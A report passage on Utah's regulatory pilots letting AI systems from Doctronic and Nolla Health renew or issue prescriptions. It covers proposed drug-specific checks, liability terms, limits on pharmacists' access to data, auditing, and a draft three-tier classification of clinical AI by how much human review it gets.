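- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which prevent blood clots: screening questions before each refill, a first supply of 30 days, a physician visit at about day 90 that includes kidney function, then a physician's review twice a year. Current laboratory values must be on file before release.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a diuretic: a basic metabolic panel, which is a blood test covering electrolytes and kidney function, on file within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90.

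It would remove flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. For long-term prednisone, it would require a physician visit at day 60 and every quarter after that. Metformin has no equivalent rule.

The memorandum doesn't record whether Doctronic adopted these proposals. It also doesn't specify whether "on file" would mean a signed laboratory report or a number the patient had typed in, or whether the pharmacist would see it.

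The Office also wanted changes to Doctronic's terms of service. The terms said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's agreement preserves patients' right to sue. According to TechTarget's summary of her commentary, Stanford researcher Michelle Mello had found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. A pharmacist without records relies partly on that accountability.

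### Acne prescriptions and the other October pilots

In October 2026 Utah expanded the programme. The new pilots include prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The state also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*). Vaidya (2026) reports that three of the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

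One of the companies, Nolla Health, may issue initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla's pilot has three stages of physician review, like Doctronic's.

Many acne treatments are less risky than an anticoagulant. But a first prescription is harder to check than a renewal, because the pharmacist has no earlier prescription to compare it with. The diagnosis is also new, so the pharmacist would need to know what the AI based it on.

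Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), is stricter than Doctronic's in some ways. For example, Nolla's terms of service may not limit its liability for harm caused by the AI. The Office had found that kind of disclaimer in Doctronic's terms.

The contract's privacy clause could limit the evidence a pharmacist receives, because it lets Nolla share patient data with pharmacists only "as necessary to issue, transmit, and fulfill prescription orders". If a pharmacist required source data before dispensing, Nolla could argue that sending the data was necessary, but the clause leaves unclear whether it would be. The patient can also direct Nolla to share her data with someone she names, which might be the simplest way for a pharmacist to get the source data.

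For outside validation, state-vetted auditors may receive data on individual patients only with identifying details removed. This protects privacy, and auditors could still calculate error rates, but they would find it hard to match a single prescription with the pharmacy's record of it. Such matching might reveal a prescription missing from Nolla's own data.

### The position in December 2026

Doctronic's agreement was due to end on 24 October 2026 unless the state granted the single permitted extension of up to twelve months. The signed agreement contains no extension. Two weeks before the end date, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic's pilot alongside those of Legion, Nolla and August AI. A pharmacist who receives a Doctronic renewal in December would need to know whether the waiver is still in force, and can't tell from the October 2025 agreement.

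The state is also working on permanent rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that on 24 November the Office posted draft language for the 2027 legislative session. It divides clinical AI into three classes:

- **Assistive** systems take no clinical action until a licensed provider decides.
- **Directive** systems act before a provider's review, under an approved written protocol.
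- **Integrated autonomous** systems diagnose, treat or prescribe "without meaningful review".

Nonalgorithmic counts a review as meaningful only if a licensed provider assesses the AI's output for that particular patient before the patient receives it. By its definitions, Doctronic's system would probably be assistive in Phase One and directive in Phase Two. In Phase Three, when physicians see at most one renewal in ten, it would look more like an integrated autonomous system.

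A pharmacist could use this classification if each prescription showed its class and, for an assistive system, included the reviewing clinician's signed attestation. The draft has no bill number yet. The Office describes it as "not set in stone" and is asking for feedback.
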